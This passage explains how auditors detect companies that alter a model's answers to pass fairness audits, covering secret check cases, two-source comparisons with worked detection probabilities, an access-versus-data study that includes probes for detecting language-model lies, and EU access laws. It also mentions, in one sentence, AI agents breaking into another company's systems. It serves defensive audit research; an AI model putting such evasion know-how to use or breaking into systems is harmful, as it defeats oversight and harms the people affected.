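The researchers' way of setting the limit can make an honest company fail the test just because its model is poor. The auditor's newer model is wrong for 16% of the lender's applicants. If that were the limit, the lender would fail even with its real answers, because its model is worse. The auditor therefore needs more than a failed test to accuse a company of fairwashing. A lender's auditor may also have no labels for the refused applicants, who matter most.

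### Keeping the choice of cases secret

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that keeps the auditor's choice of cases secret. The company has to answer a large set of cases. The auditor reads the answers for a random subset using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for looking up entries without revealing which ones. The subset includes a few check cases for which the auditor already knows what the company's model should answer.

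If the company altered a share s of its answers, and each of k check cases has a chance q of going unrecognised, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × s)^k

If the lender alters 60 of its 2,000 answers, that is 3%. With q at 0.8, ten check cases would give a 22% chance of detection, and fifty would give 70%. These figures assume the auditor knows for certain how the lender usually answers those cases. Knowing who repaid isn't enough, since the lender's honest answers are often wrong. One source for the usual answers is the company's own public service.

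In calculations on credit card, COMPAS and hate speech data, the protocol often roughly doubled the chance of detection for the same number of answers read. That may overstate the benefit, because Godinot and colleagues used the smallest number of alterations that could be enough to pass an ordinary audit, but included a safety margin against an unlucky draw in the number for their own protocol. A company might manage with fewer. Small groups also remained a problem. On the hate speech data, where the smaller group made up about 8% of cases, detection was unlikely even with 50 check cases.

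### Comparing the audit interface with what users receive

An auditor can check the company's answers against an independent record of what users receive. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that without such a record, the auditor can't detect that answers were altered if the altered answers meet the fairness threshold. The 2026 version of their study develops a two-source audit, which compares the record with answers from the company's audit interface. An auditor of the lender, for example, could collect decision letters from applicants and submit the same applications through the audit interface.

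A single mismatch between the two sources would raise suspicion if they recorded the same information, but often they don't. A hiring tool's audit interface may ask for the applicant's gender, while the public version receives only a CV. The auditor then needs a rule (a "proxy" in the study) to match the two. In the main experiment, the proxy guesses gender from the first name and is right 94.2% of the time.

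With 127 checks, the proxy's own mistakes produce about seven mismatches even if the company is honest:

127 × 0.058 ≈ 7.4

If the company has altered a share g of its answers, the chance of a mismatch on each check is

g × 0.942 + (1 − g) × 0.058

The first term covers altered answers that the proxy matches correctly, and the second covers unaltered answers that it gets wrong. If g is 10%, the chance of a mismatch is 14.6%, so the auditor should expect about 19 mismatches. An honest company would have 13 or more only about 3% of the time, while one that altered 10% of its answers would do so about 94% of the time.

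The experiment used 127 of its 750 queries for checks and had a detection rate of 70%. The model predicted incomes from census data, and the simulated alteration affected 32% of the unfavourable predictions for women. The 32% isn't comparable with the 10%, because it excludes men, as well as women with favourable predictions. By the formula, a detection rate of 70% corresponds to altering about 6% of all the answers checked. The rate also depended on which answers were altered, ranging from 37% to 80% across four patterns. About 340 checks raised it to 100% in the main experiment, but using more queries for checks leaves fewer for measuring the disparity.

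To choose the number of checks, the auditor has to know how small an alteration could make an unfair company appear to pass. The study gives a formula for this, but the printed version has an error. It divides by 0.8 − 1/Y, where Y is the acceptance rate in the favoured group. Since Y can't be more than 1, the result is always negative. Reworking the study's own equations, and ignoring sampling error, gives

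smallest share of refusals altered = (0.8 − R)/(1/Y − R)

where R is the true ratio of acceptance rates. For the lender, R is 0.71 and Y is 0.70, so the share is 12% of group A's refusals. These are the same 60 people as before, only 3% of all 2,000 answers. The auditor should then expect about 11 mismatches in 127 checks, and would have only a 28% chance of finding 13 or more. Making all 127 checks in group A would raise the chance to 66%, if the proxy is equally accurate there. With a perfect record of what users received, where one mismatch is enough, the chance would be 98% even with checks spread over both groups. A mildly unfair company is therefore harder to catch than a very unfair one, and a more accurate record can help more than extra checks.

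The auditor must not take the proxy's accuracy from the company. If the company claimed that the proxy was right only 85.4% of the time, the auditor would expect about 19 mismatches from an honest company, and the 19 caused by altered answers would look normal. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues recommend estimating the accuracy from outside sources such as a census, a survey or a journalistic investigation. The auditor also has to measure the accuracy again for each population. Everyone in the experiment had one of 20 popular French first names, so the proxy might do much worse on a real list of applicants.

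Too many mismatches show that the two sources differ, but not why. The company may have updated its model between the two sets of answers, or may run the audit interface with different numerical settings. In Zhang and Chu's tests, one such setting changed 1.8% of a model's decisions, which would add about two mismatches in 127 checks. The auditor can help rule out these causes by collecting both sets of answers at the same time and asking the company about its settings. If the second source is the company's public website, the company must not be able to tell the auditor from an ordinary user.

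The two-source audit gives separate verdicts on fairness and consistency, because a company can be unfair without hiding it. The audit assumes the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers an auditor who colludes with the company, in a system where several auditors pool their results. Its method compares each auditor's new reports with that auditor's earlier ones, not with other auditors' reports, so an honest auditor whose results are unusual isn't penalised.

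### What access, data and computing power contribute

Auditors usually ask for more access to the model, and companies resist to protect trade secrets and privacy. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much an auditor gains from more access, compared with more data or computing power.

The researchers simulated auditors with small neural networks, called probes, and varied their access, data and compute. Access ranged from the model's yes-or-no prediction, through its raw score, to its hidden layers, which are the intermediate calculations between input and output. Data meant the number of queries, and compute meant the size of the probe. In one task, the probe estimated a classifier's demographic parity gap. In another, it judged whether a reported response belonged to the query or came from a different input. The researchers trained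 1,650 small classifiers for the first task and 1,500 for the second.

| More of | Estimating a gap: fall in average error | Detecting altered answers: gain in AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | 1 to 3 points | About 0.19 |
| Data | 4 to 10 points, with larger probes | Helpful up to about 100 queries per model |
| Compute | 2 to 10 points | Little, beyond the smallest probes |

To measure a fairness gap, an auditor mainly needs enough of the model's outputs, because the gap is a difference between two averages of them. An altered answer is harder to detect from outputs because it can look plausible. With only yes-or-no predictions, the probes did no better than guessing (an AUC of 0.5), however much data or compute they had. On average, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUC, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input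 probably helped because it retains details of the input that later layers lose.

The probes had no private labels and no record of what users received, so their failure with yes-or-no predictions isn't evidence against the two-source audit. Auditors can also use an outside record, which doesn't require the company to reveal how its model works.

Sometimes one resource can partly replace another. In a third task, detecting lies by large language models, probes with 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers reached an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.92 for probes with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Goyal and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators specify access, data and compute together for each kind of audit. But the classifiers in the two fairness tasks had only five inputs and synthetic training data, so their figures are a poor guide to how much of each a bank's auditor would need.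 The general pattern is more believable because there is a clear reason for it.

### Which laws give auditors access

An auditor without a legal right to access depends on what the company allows. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. The researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues.

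The EU's AI Act gives regulators much stronger rights over high-risk systems. Under *Article 74* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the national authorities enforcing the act can get full access to a system's documentation and its training, validation and test data when their work requires it. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. For systems used by banks, the authority is normally the financial supervisor.

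The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the AI Act in July. The Commission's AI Office can now order companies to give access to the systems it supervises, appoint outside auditors, and fine companies for misleading information. Public bodies that enforce discrimination law can obtain documents through the national authorities. But the regulation also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

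A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company chooses the auditor, subject to rules on independence. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the company to give the auditor access to data, algorithmic systems, test environments, staff and premises. Researchers can also request data if they meet the conditions listed in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, which include belonging to a research organisation, having no commercial interests and disclosing their funding.

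The company controls the test environment, so auditors with access to it still can't be sure what users receive. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues want audit rules to guarantee access to the public interface as well, and they think both EU laws neglect this.
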